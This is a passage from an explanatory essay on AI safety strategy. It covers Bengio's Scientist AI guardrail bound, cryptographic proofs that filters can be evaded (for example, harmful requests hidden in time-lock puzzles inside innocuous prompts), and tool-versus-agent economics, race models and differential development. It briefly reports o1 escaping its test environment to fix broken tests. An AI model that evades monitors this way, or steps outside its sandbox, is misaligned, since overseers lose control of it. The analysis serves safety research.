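The symmetry doesn't exclude every goal. In one of the paper's examples, forecasts influence whether a point moves left or right along a line. A predictor with the mirror symmetry can't pull the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. It could still pull the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image. According to the paper, the formal requirement is difficult to check from a system's behaviour alone, and its relationship to the plain-language rule isn't fully worked out. For now, an auditor would probably have to inspect the training code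 and the records of which versions the developers kept.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training without a reward for harm could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit the designers chose, compared with never answering anything. The theorem says that at every training step $t$,

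$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both definitions sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors in each band is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions. Training may favour the dangerous predictors in a band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which it can multiply their share.

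The bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands is too. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were instead a trillion, the limit would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The safety case therefore depends on whether the two quantities are small, and according to the paper, nobody can directly compute either in practice.

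They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. A system trying to escape human control, for example, would have to misjudge one risky step after another as safe, and random errors are unlikely to form such a pattern. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards predictors that cause $H$. Training could still favour these predictors if dangerousness happened to correlate with something that lowers the loss.

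The first expectation is hard to test for trained predictors, where it matters most. They have low loss, which a randomly initialised network almost never has, so researchers can't estimate the fraction that are dangerous by sampling untrained networks. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among trained ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

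The argument also depends on the exact posterior being safe when the guardrail filters its answers. But the guardrail checks answers one at a time, so small increases in risk can accumulate. If the threshold is 0.1, a hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of $H$ by 0.09 would all pass. If their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 9, which multiplies the odds of disaster by about 8,000. The authors say that a real deployment would need to limit the total, for example with a risk budget shared across all answers.

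### Toy calculation with coordinated errors

Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate the danger of $k$ separate answers, and each error has probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance of making all of them is

$$p^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 10$, this is $10^{-20}$. Bengio and colleagues give a larger example in which a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users through 100 wrongly approved messages each. With the same error rate, the chance is $10^{-20000}$. They present this as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

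Now suppose that with probability $c = 0.001$ the predictor has a single flaw that causes all $k$ errors. Without the flaw, let each error have an independent probability $p'$ of about 0.009, so that the overall chance of any one error is still 1%. The chance of making all of them is then

$$c + (1-c)(p')^k$$

For $k = 10$ this is almost exactly one in 1,000, even if the disaster requires 10,000 errors. A tester who measured each type of error separately would find the same 1% rate in both cases.

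A common cause like this is quite plausible in a neural network because the same parameters produce every answer. The network might learn a feature that responds to questions about the effects of releasing an answer, and that feature might lower every estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring a substantial share of the training questions to be about harm. A flaw that affected all the questions about harm would then raise the loss, and training would tend to correct it, but one that affected only one training question in a million would raise the loss much less and might survive.

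The paper's technical argument treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, of which ten matter for the harmful plan. If every direction is equally likely, those ten account for 0.1% of the squared error on average, and the chance that they account for at least half is less than one in $10^{1490}$. The paper acknowledges that harmful errors could be less improbable than this if they lie along directions that barely change the loss, since many predictors in a band may differ in those directions. A shared flaw that training rarely tests could be one such direction.

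They also offer a simpler argument that avoids $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation the predictor should approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the fully trained predictor should be too. This argument doesn't cover partly trained predictors, and in practice training will always stop short of the limit.

### What the paper leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor acquires hidden goals. It doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, and Bengio says that even a safe method needs governance, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). It also doesn't cover unintentional errors. If the dataset contains no evidence that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may rate it as safe, and a perfect predictor would repeat the error. That predictor isn't dangerous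 under the theorem's definition, which measures danger by the posterior's estimates.

The result also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor. For example, a scaffold could query the predictor for which of a thousand actions would most increase a company's profits, carry out the best one and repeat. The whole system would be an agent, even though the predictor inside it has no goals. The authors prefer this arrangement because people can read the agent's goal in ordinary code, but they leave its safety to future work.

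The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, which could prove a large gap. The system must treat a thermometer reading as a measurement and a table in a company brochure as a claim. If a labelling program gets this wrong for one manufacturer, every estimate about that manufacturer's products could be wrong in the same direction. The error would be in the dataset, so it would affect the posterior itself, and the theorem wouldn't account for it.

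Another open problem is information the network uses but never expresses. The explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences that the predictor finds consistent with one another, which should expose some hidden reasoning. However, Scientist AI's designers accept that a network might encode beliefs that no statement expresses, and might produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

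LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". In the theory, moving closer to the posterior improves both. But a user may still notice a trade-off when the guardrail withholds an accurate answer. LawZero also acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

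### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper contains mathematics and informal argument but no experimental results. LawZero's list of its research includes an experiment by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues that tested whether language models detect interference with their internal activity. They used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a chosen sentence, the researchers switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which sentence they had disturbed.

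All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The largest Qwen model did so without examples, and its accuracy improved as the interference grew stronger. Some developers switch off signals during training and add noise during use, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. These results are relevant to Bengio's worries about current models, but they don't test his alternative, Scientist AI.

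LawZero has published no experiment that tests Scientist AI at frontier scale. The paper proposes several smaller tests, such as checking whether a predictor gives the same probability to two wordings of one claim, and whether it distinguishes "the drug is harmless" from "the manufacturer said the drug is harmless". Researchers could also retrain an existing language model on labelled data and compare its honesty with the original's. That would be cheaper than training one from scratch, though the model would already have learned from unlabelled text. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

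### Whether a separate guardrail can work

Those products would watch other companies' agents, and Bengio considers this the most important short-term safety use of Scientist AI. He argues that a guard needs no goals of its own because it only has to predict whether an action would cause harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) challenges the plan with proofs about filters, which are programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs without access to its internal workings.

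The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message that is quick to create but takes a known amount of computing time to open. Cryptographers believe that running more computers in parallel can't shorten this time, because each step needs the result of the last. Suppose a model can spend an hour on a prompt and its filter can spend a minute. An attacker locks a request for a nerve agent in a puzzle that takes half an hour to solve. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, so the attacker can encode the puzzle in the wording of what looks like an ordinary question about gardening. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request, but the filter doesn't have time to uncover it. A stricter filter could block these prompts only by blocking innocent ones too, because it can't tell them apart.

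Two further proofs show that even a filter with far more computing time fails if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Another proof covers filters that check a model's answers. For any model, it is possible to construct a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

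These proofs show that such models can exist, under standard assumptions about cryptography, but not that any company has built one. Although the paper concedes that its constructions are contrived, it points out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The proofs are a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but they don't establish how often a good filter would fail in practice.

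Ball and colleagues apply their results to the 2025 proposal. A guard weaker than the agent can miss hidden instructions. If the guard is as capable as the agent and costs about as much to run, they see no clear reason to use the untrusted agent.

The 2026 paper neither cites nor answers them. Its theorem can be compatible with their result, because it concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, whereas they start from a model that someone has built to be harmful. When Scientist AI checks its own answers, the guard is also the same network as the system it guards, so it isn't weaker. Their objection is stronger when Scientist AI guards another company's agent. LawZero could answer that the agent does things a predictor doesn't, such as running a laboratory or negotiating with suppliers, and that watching its actions reveals more than reading its prompts. For example,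 an agent that has unlocked a request for a nerve agent still has to order the ingredients. Watching actions would help against many attacks, but not where nobody can recognise the harm in an action before it happens.

When Bengio launched LawZero with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, he said the guard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

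## The case that competition will produce agents first

A safe design can shape the first transformative systems only if somebody pays to build it at full scale. Most of the people who could pay need to please customers and keep up with rivals, so some critics expect agents to come first even if tools would be safer.

### Most software acts without asking

Karnofsky thought AI would naturally develop as tools, because most software makes suggestions and leaves the decision to a person. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky answered that this is true only of the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval, and factory robots move parts themselves instead of directing a worker to do it. Programmers involve a person when the person's advice is useful enough to justify asking for it, and Yudkowsky thought it usually isn't.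 He found exceptions mainly where machines couldn't yet do the whole job, such as proofs in which a mathematician suggests a route and a program follows it.

His examples are small decisions that machines make constantly. But when a company decides whether to start a clinical trial, asking a person adds little to the cost. Software could therefore make nearly all decisions while people still made most of the important ones.

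Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky is mostly about safety. Karnofsky had sketched a tool that scores every possible action, but Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner can't check every route. It has to search using rules of thumb, and its answer depends partly on which ones it uses. Harder problems need more inventive searches. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, so a tool that could improve on such work would have to do original research and write its own code.

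A planning tool would have to explain its results. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Rewarding the tool for explanations that people understand and believe could cause other problems, because explanations change what people do. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe planning tool would require largely the same specialists and kind of work as building a safe agent.

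If he was right, a developer who chooses the tool saves little safety work and still gives up whatever extra money the agent would have earned.

### When a person slows the work

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* tries to show how large that extra value could become. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let $h$ be the share of the original time that a person spends reviewing, and suppose everything else becomes $k$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

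$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If human review takes half of a process's time, making the rest twice as fast makes the whole process 1.33 times as fast, and making the rest ten times as fast makes it 1.82 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that kept a person in the loop in this way would be at a crippling disadvantage.

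The speed gained by dropping the human reviewer also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a program takes 30 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes 30 minutes to check it. Dropping the check doubles the speed. Once the program needs only three minutes, dropping the check cuts the total from 33 minutes to three, which is 11 times as fast. A company that easily decided to keep the check at first may find it much harder to keep as the program gets faster.

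Hiring more people lets the company check several reports at once, which helps if it mainly wants more reports. But each report still has to wait for its own check, so this doesn't help when reports are urgent. Checking only one report in ten would cut the average time to six minutes and keep some human oversight. But people wouldn't decide on each result, so the system would no longer be a tool in the strict sense.

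Human involvement can also make a system's results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Gwern reports that by about 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes just a misplaced click. He also describes YouTube replacing a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

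*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose a manager asks a tool for the cheapest way to run a drug trial. The tool must make good use of everything the manager controls, including the tool itself. Its best plan may be for the manager to let it write to the hospitals and negotiate the fees. The argument doesn't depend on the tool wanting more power, because the recommendation may simply be correct.

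Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to persist.

### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking, as well as faster, because learning itself involves choices. A system can learn which parts of an input to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to study and which experiments to run. Better thinking would give developers a reason to choose agents even for problems that reward careful thought, where speed alone might not be enough.

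Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within about one milligram, the dose above which a chemical kills cells, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. With randomly chosen doses, it would need roughly a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024.

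For some tasks, a fixed dataset may contain almost nothing useful. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains few successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can make progress. Likewise, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

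Not all of these examples require an agent that acts in the real world. A tool could display "test 500 milligrams next" and leave the test to a technician, as Karnofsky's tools were supposed to do, and a technician could easily handle ten such requests. AlphaGo needed far too many games for people to approve each move, but it played them on a simulated board and affected nobody. The argument is most convincing for skills that a system can learn only by acting in the real world, such as running a company, where each attempt takes time and may do harm.

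Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can. If $T$ is the set of ways a tool can behave, $A$ is the set of ways an agent can behave, and $V$ is the value of the result, then

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi) \quad \text{because } T \subseteq A$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers can only build what training produces. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore build a tool that is better than any agent it could build.

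The proof also leaves out safety costs. Suppose a tool earns a company 100 units a year, while an agent earns 130 but has a 1% chance of an accident costing 5,000. The expected cost of the accident is 50, so the agent is worth 80. A company that had to pay for the whole accident would choose the tool. If other people bore four-fifths of the damage, the company's expected loss would be only 10, and it would choose the agent because the agent would be worth 120 to it.

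An agent that only communicates may be less safe than a tool, because it could still choose its words to produce the effects that its training rewarded. Gwern's proof that the two are equivalent covers only what each can do.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The argument so far has treated each developer as weighing the costs alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who also fear each other. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

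A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can only overtake by choosing a level below $s - \Delta$, so it can expect slightly less than $s - \Delta$ from doing so. If it stays behind, it can expect $(1-e)s$, the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of that success to a rival. Staying behind is at least as good when

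$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \Delta / e$$

The leader therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or full safety if that number is above 1.

To put this in months, suppose full precautions would take a year, so one unit of score is worth 12 months. The leader can then afford its lead divided by the enmity, up to 12 months:

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
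|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months of precautions | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

With a three-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes six months of precautions and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. It can take precautions for twice as long as its lead because the other team would have to cut its own to three months to draw level, and the extra risk isn't worth it to that team. At an enmity of 1, the leader can take only three months of precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

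The same calculation gives a reason to work on safer designs. If full safety took four months instead of twelve, and both teams could use the faster method, the leader in the 50% case could spend all four months on safety. A safer design can therefore win the race if it adds little enough delay. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend research into approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

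The model also has the surprising result that making teams' capabilities public can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have random capabilities, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. At an enmity of 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster if everyone's capability is public, but 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With five teams the figures are 83% and 80%. The 2013 paper described real AI research as close to the case where nobody knows. By 2026 developers were publishing test scores with each release, which is closer to the public case.

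The figures depend on three strong assumptions: the first AI decides everything, all teams suffer equally from a disaster, and safety never makes a product more attractive. If several developers can share the market, a developer loses less by finishing second than the model assumes. The model is most useful for showing that a developer's willingness to make sacrifices for safety depends on its lead and its fear of rivals, as well as on how much it cares about safety.

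### From text predictors to agents, 2020 to 2026

The systems developers built after 2020 didn't quite fit either side's expectations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, learned to predict text in a large fixed collection. It could only write, which made it look like a tool, but it could write as a character with goals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern writes that he had thought the danger of a tool planning like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated agents.

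OpenAI then used human ratings to make its models more helpful, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT, which answered people's questions in conversation. Gwern notes that the raters were easily fooled by fluent mistakes and by claims outside their knowledge. Still, most users treated ChatGPT much like an oracle, asking for an answer and deciding for themselves what to do with it.

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. During one test, o1 escaped its test environment to fix the broken tests, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It adds that AI companies also pursue agency deliberately, because users want it and it makes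 business sense.

By 2025 several companies were selling agents that could write and run code. Reinforcement learning also became a much larger part of training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to use as much computing power as the original text prediction, or more. The results they list include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, with draft patches.

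Measurements of task length show how quickly this happened. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. A later correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that.

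AI companies also use agents to build better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. If the other 74% took 74% of the time and got no faster, by Amdahl's law research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its share instantly. If Claude's share were 90%, the limit would be ten times. A company in a race therefore has a strong incentive to give agents the rest of the work.

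*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

This record supports Karnofsky on one important point, because the first widely useful general systems mostly answered questions, and people could use them for years without giving them any power to act. The record also counts against Gwern's claim about learning, at least for that period, because models acquired most of their general ability by predicting fixed text rather than by acting.

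Gwern's economic prediction was much more accurate. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release, companies had turned question-answering systems into agents and spent heavily on training them to act. The early systems are also weak evidence that researchers can choose which kind of AI comes first. Predicting text was the method that worked, and it would probably have come first even if nobody had proposed oracles as a safety measure. Oracles did come before agents, but they weren't the first transformative AI, because they hadn't changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution by the time agents arrived.

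### Agency around a predictor

Supporters of non-agentic designs can reply that customers want useful work and don't much care what kind of model does it. A developer could sell them an agent made from a predictor and a scaffold, the kind that Bengio and colleagues prefer.

This has some theoretical support. Genewein and colleagues discuss a mathematical ideal of a general agent, which no real computer can run. Recent work suggests that a predictor could supply most of the difficult part of such an agent, with explicit planning added on top. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely modern scaffolds follow that design, and how far models trained with reinforcement learning have instead learned to make decisions internally.

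Whether a predictor plus a scaffold can compete with agents depends on how much performance it gives up. Companies' heavy spending on reinforcement learning suggests that they find this design inadequate. However, Bengio's rule against rewarding a system for its effects excludes only part of that training. If most of the improvement comes from problems with known answers, which the rule appears to allow, a predictor could benefit too. If it comes from practice at acting, the safer design will fall behind on the tasks that customers want agents for.

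A goal that people can read in the scaffold's code may still be a bad one. For example, "Recruit 400 patients by March" doesn't rule out methods the company would object to, and an honest predictor could help the scaffold find a harmful way to meet that goal.

### Customers, courts and regulators

The argument from competition assumes that the market rewards speed and autonomy more than control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, dispute this. They see AI as a normal technology that, like electricity, will take decades to spread through the economy, and they expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business.

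Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes. They accept that companies have often raced to cut safety, as in meatpacking, mining and early aviation, but argue that the races ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of their own accidents.

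Liability works this way in the example of the tool and the agent, where the company builds the agent if outsiders bear four-fifths of the damage and the tool if it has to pay for all of it. But courts need to know who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms recommendation systems cause, and where markets and regulators have done much less than in transport. A company also can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so liability is weakest against the accidents that worry AI safety researchers most.

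Even where these pressures work, they don't necessarily favour tools. Caution helped Waymo succeed among self-driving car companies, but its passengers still chose an agent over a route planner. The essay concedes that if a person must approve every action, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe competitor. It recommends measures that fit autonomous systems, including audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions and access only to what a task requires, none of which requires companies to build oracles.

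The essay also leaves out military AI, where secrecy and fear of an enemy can outweigh ordinary liability. It treats races to deploy AI as a greater concern than races to develop it, on the grounds that both benefits and harms are likely to come mainly from deployment. That reasoning fits Birch, the imaginary company that sold an assistant to hospitals and ministries, but Alder kept its system in-house, so it had no customers to reassure and no product to license. A developer in Alder's position can use agents to speed up its own research before any outsider can refuse them.

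## The case for steering the order of AI's uses

If competition favours agents, a researcher with a safer design may have little influence over what companies build. But design doesn't determine what people use AI for first. The same model can write advertisements, check a minister's facts or run experiments on its successor, and each use needs its own data, software and customers. Researchers at Forethought argue that funders and technologists can change which uses mature first, and that early uses affect how well people handle later ones.

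### Three possible orders

Forethought describes three hypothetical paths. In the first, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. Extremely capable agents then arrive in a world whose institutions are much like today's. Someone who expected this would prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown, but would leave most other problems until superintelligent systems could help.

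The second path is a turbocharged economy, in which agents take on larger and larger tasks in many industries and people learn to manage them by trial and error. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people. By the time anyone builds much more capable systems, different groups may hold power and many people may have lost their jobs. Forethought would prepare by developing legal and technical rules for agents of roughly human ability and by keeping power from concentrating.

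On the third path, "epistemics first", far more capable agents arrive only after AI has changed how people find out what is true and make decisions. This earlier AI works mostly as background infrastructure on platforms people already use. Large groups may then be able to agree on how to handle the agents, so it makes sense to plan for more ambitious agreements than current institutions could manage. But the same systems could mislead millions of people at once, so somebody has to work out how to measure which ones deserve trust.

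Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to want better decision-making early. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. An AI adviser would be most useful in such a crisis if leaders had learned beforehand when to trust it.

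One objection is that the most capable agents matter most, so people should prepare for them directly. Forethought thinks this is a bet on the silent path, in which AI changes little before those agents arrive. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so weaker systems should be able to change a great deal before then, and people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough.

By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. The spread of commercial agents looked more like the turbocharged economy than the silent path. But agents were also doing a growing share of Anthropic's AI research, so other uses may have little time to mature before agents do most of that research.

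### Tools that people can use alongside agents

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues offer a more general way to decide what to speed up. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose looking across a whole set of technologies for ones that reduce the risks of others, and changing when they arrive. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a post announcing the paper, they define four categories. Applied to AI, the categories might look like this:

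| Category | Effect | Example outside AI | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Fossil fuel power plants | An autonomous research agent that nobody knows how to make safe |
| Safety | Reduces harm by modifying the risky technology | Carbon capture at a power plant | A training method that makes agents less deceptive |
| Defensive | Reduces risk without modifying the risky technology | Encryption that quantum computers can't break | A forecasting tool that warns regulators about new capabilities |
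| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | An oracle that people use instead of an agent |

Oracles and tool AI are substitutes for agents and have to win customers away from them, but a defensive tool can be useful without replacing any agents. For example, a regulator can benefit from a forecasting tool even if every company it regulates keeps its agents. The argument that agents are faster and more profitable is therefore much weaker against defensive uses of AI than against oracles.

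Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also considers steering the designs themselves, for example by favouring language models in scaffolds over agents trained as a single system, because people can see more of what a scaffold does. The appendices warn that well-funded companies often develop the dominant designs, so competing with them could be very expensive, and that some designs may win whatever anyone does. Uses may therefore be easier to steer, but a boost to one application may disappear once the market catches up. A successful change to a design could last longer, because later developers build on earlier designs.

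### Forecasting tools before research agents

Suppose a funder wants governments to have good AI forecasting tools before any company has an agent that can do months of AI research alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to care about this order. Automating AI research could affect whether dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them, and better forecasts could help people prepare.

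*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes several ways to make such an application available sooner. The funder could pay for a dataset of past questions and their outcomes, and for a benchmark that scores new forecasts. It could commission a scaffold that searches for evidence and combines several estimates. It could also persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for the work, and help a ministry test the tool on ordinary questions so that officials would be ready to use it as soon as the models were good enough.

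Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think an obviously profitable application might be brought forward by a few weeks or months, and a neglected one could be brought forward by many months or even years. They don't expect anyone to speed up an important application by decades. Traders and insurers already have reason to pay for good forecasts, so a funder would probably achieve more by supporting forecasts on questions they ignore, such as when an AI system will first be able to design a dangerous virus.

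Even a small gain could change the order. In a hypothetical example, research agents would arrive in month 24 and a good forecasting tool in month 27. If funding brought the tool forward by nine months, to month 18, officials would have it for six months before the agents arrived and might use that time to set up inspections of AI laboratories. If inspections required legislation that took a year, however, six months would be too short, and an accurate forecast would help only people who already had the power to act.

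### Which technologies count as protective

The strategy assumes that funders can tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about this, and that each thinks the answer is obvious. Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles seems defensive, but many analysts argued that it would make the United States more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, but they might also let companies and governments influence what people think.

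People also disagree about superintelligence, which was on Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote. Bostrom expected it to advise on policy and to shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of self-replicating nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen points out that it would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He wonders whether people's lists simply reflect the dangers they hear most about, since in 2002 they heard far more about nanotechnology than AI. But he has come to think it plausible that protective work will need superintelligence, so he hasn't settled whether it should be promoted.

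Forecasting tools are open to the same doubt. A regulator can use a forecast as a warning, but a company could learn from the same forecast that its rival is three months ahead, and might respond by cutting its safety tests. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, making capabilities public can raise the risk of disaster. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that small groups could use coordination tools to take power and keep it.

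The best reply comes from *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter by Anders Sandberg that is partly based on his joint work with Sandbrink. Sandberg accepts that people sometimes badly misjudge a technology's effects. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. But Sandberg argues that unreliable judgement can still be useful. Effects are easier to foresee when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree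 more about what would make it safer.

This works well for a tool with one direct effect, such as software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, as Sandberg himself says, because their effects are hard to predict and often mixed. Forecasting falls in between, since the task is narrow but almost anyone can use the results for almost any purpose.

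Sandbrink and colleagues have also narrowed their claim. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called the approach a principle of responsible innovation. A 2023 revision describes it as one lens for reducing a specific risk, which should suggest options for broader assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the focus on specific risks. This makes the first judgement easier, because analysts can ask whether a missile shield would stop missiles before they ask whether it would make war more likely, although they still have to answer the second question before building one.

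Sandberg's other argument is that a good project needs only one funder to recognise it. Suppose ten funders judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful project. The chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects that look protective. If each of ten funders has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting one, the chance that at least one funds it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Having many funders therefore helps only if most of the projects they consider are good, or if they share their assessments before funding the doubtful ones.

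The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that tools for detecting weaknesses in software can also help attackers exploit them. A bank that runs such a tool and fixes what it finds within a day is safer, but a hospital that takes six months to install updates may be worse off once attackers have the tool too. Whether the tool is protective therefore depends partly on who gets it first and how quickly they can use it.

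### Whether general agents would come sooner

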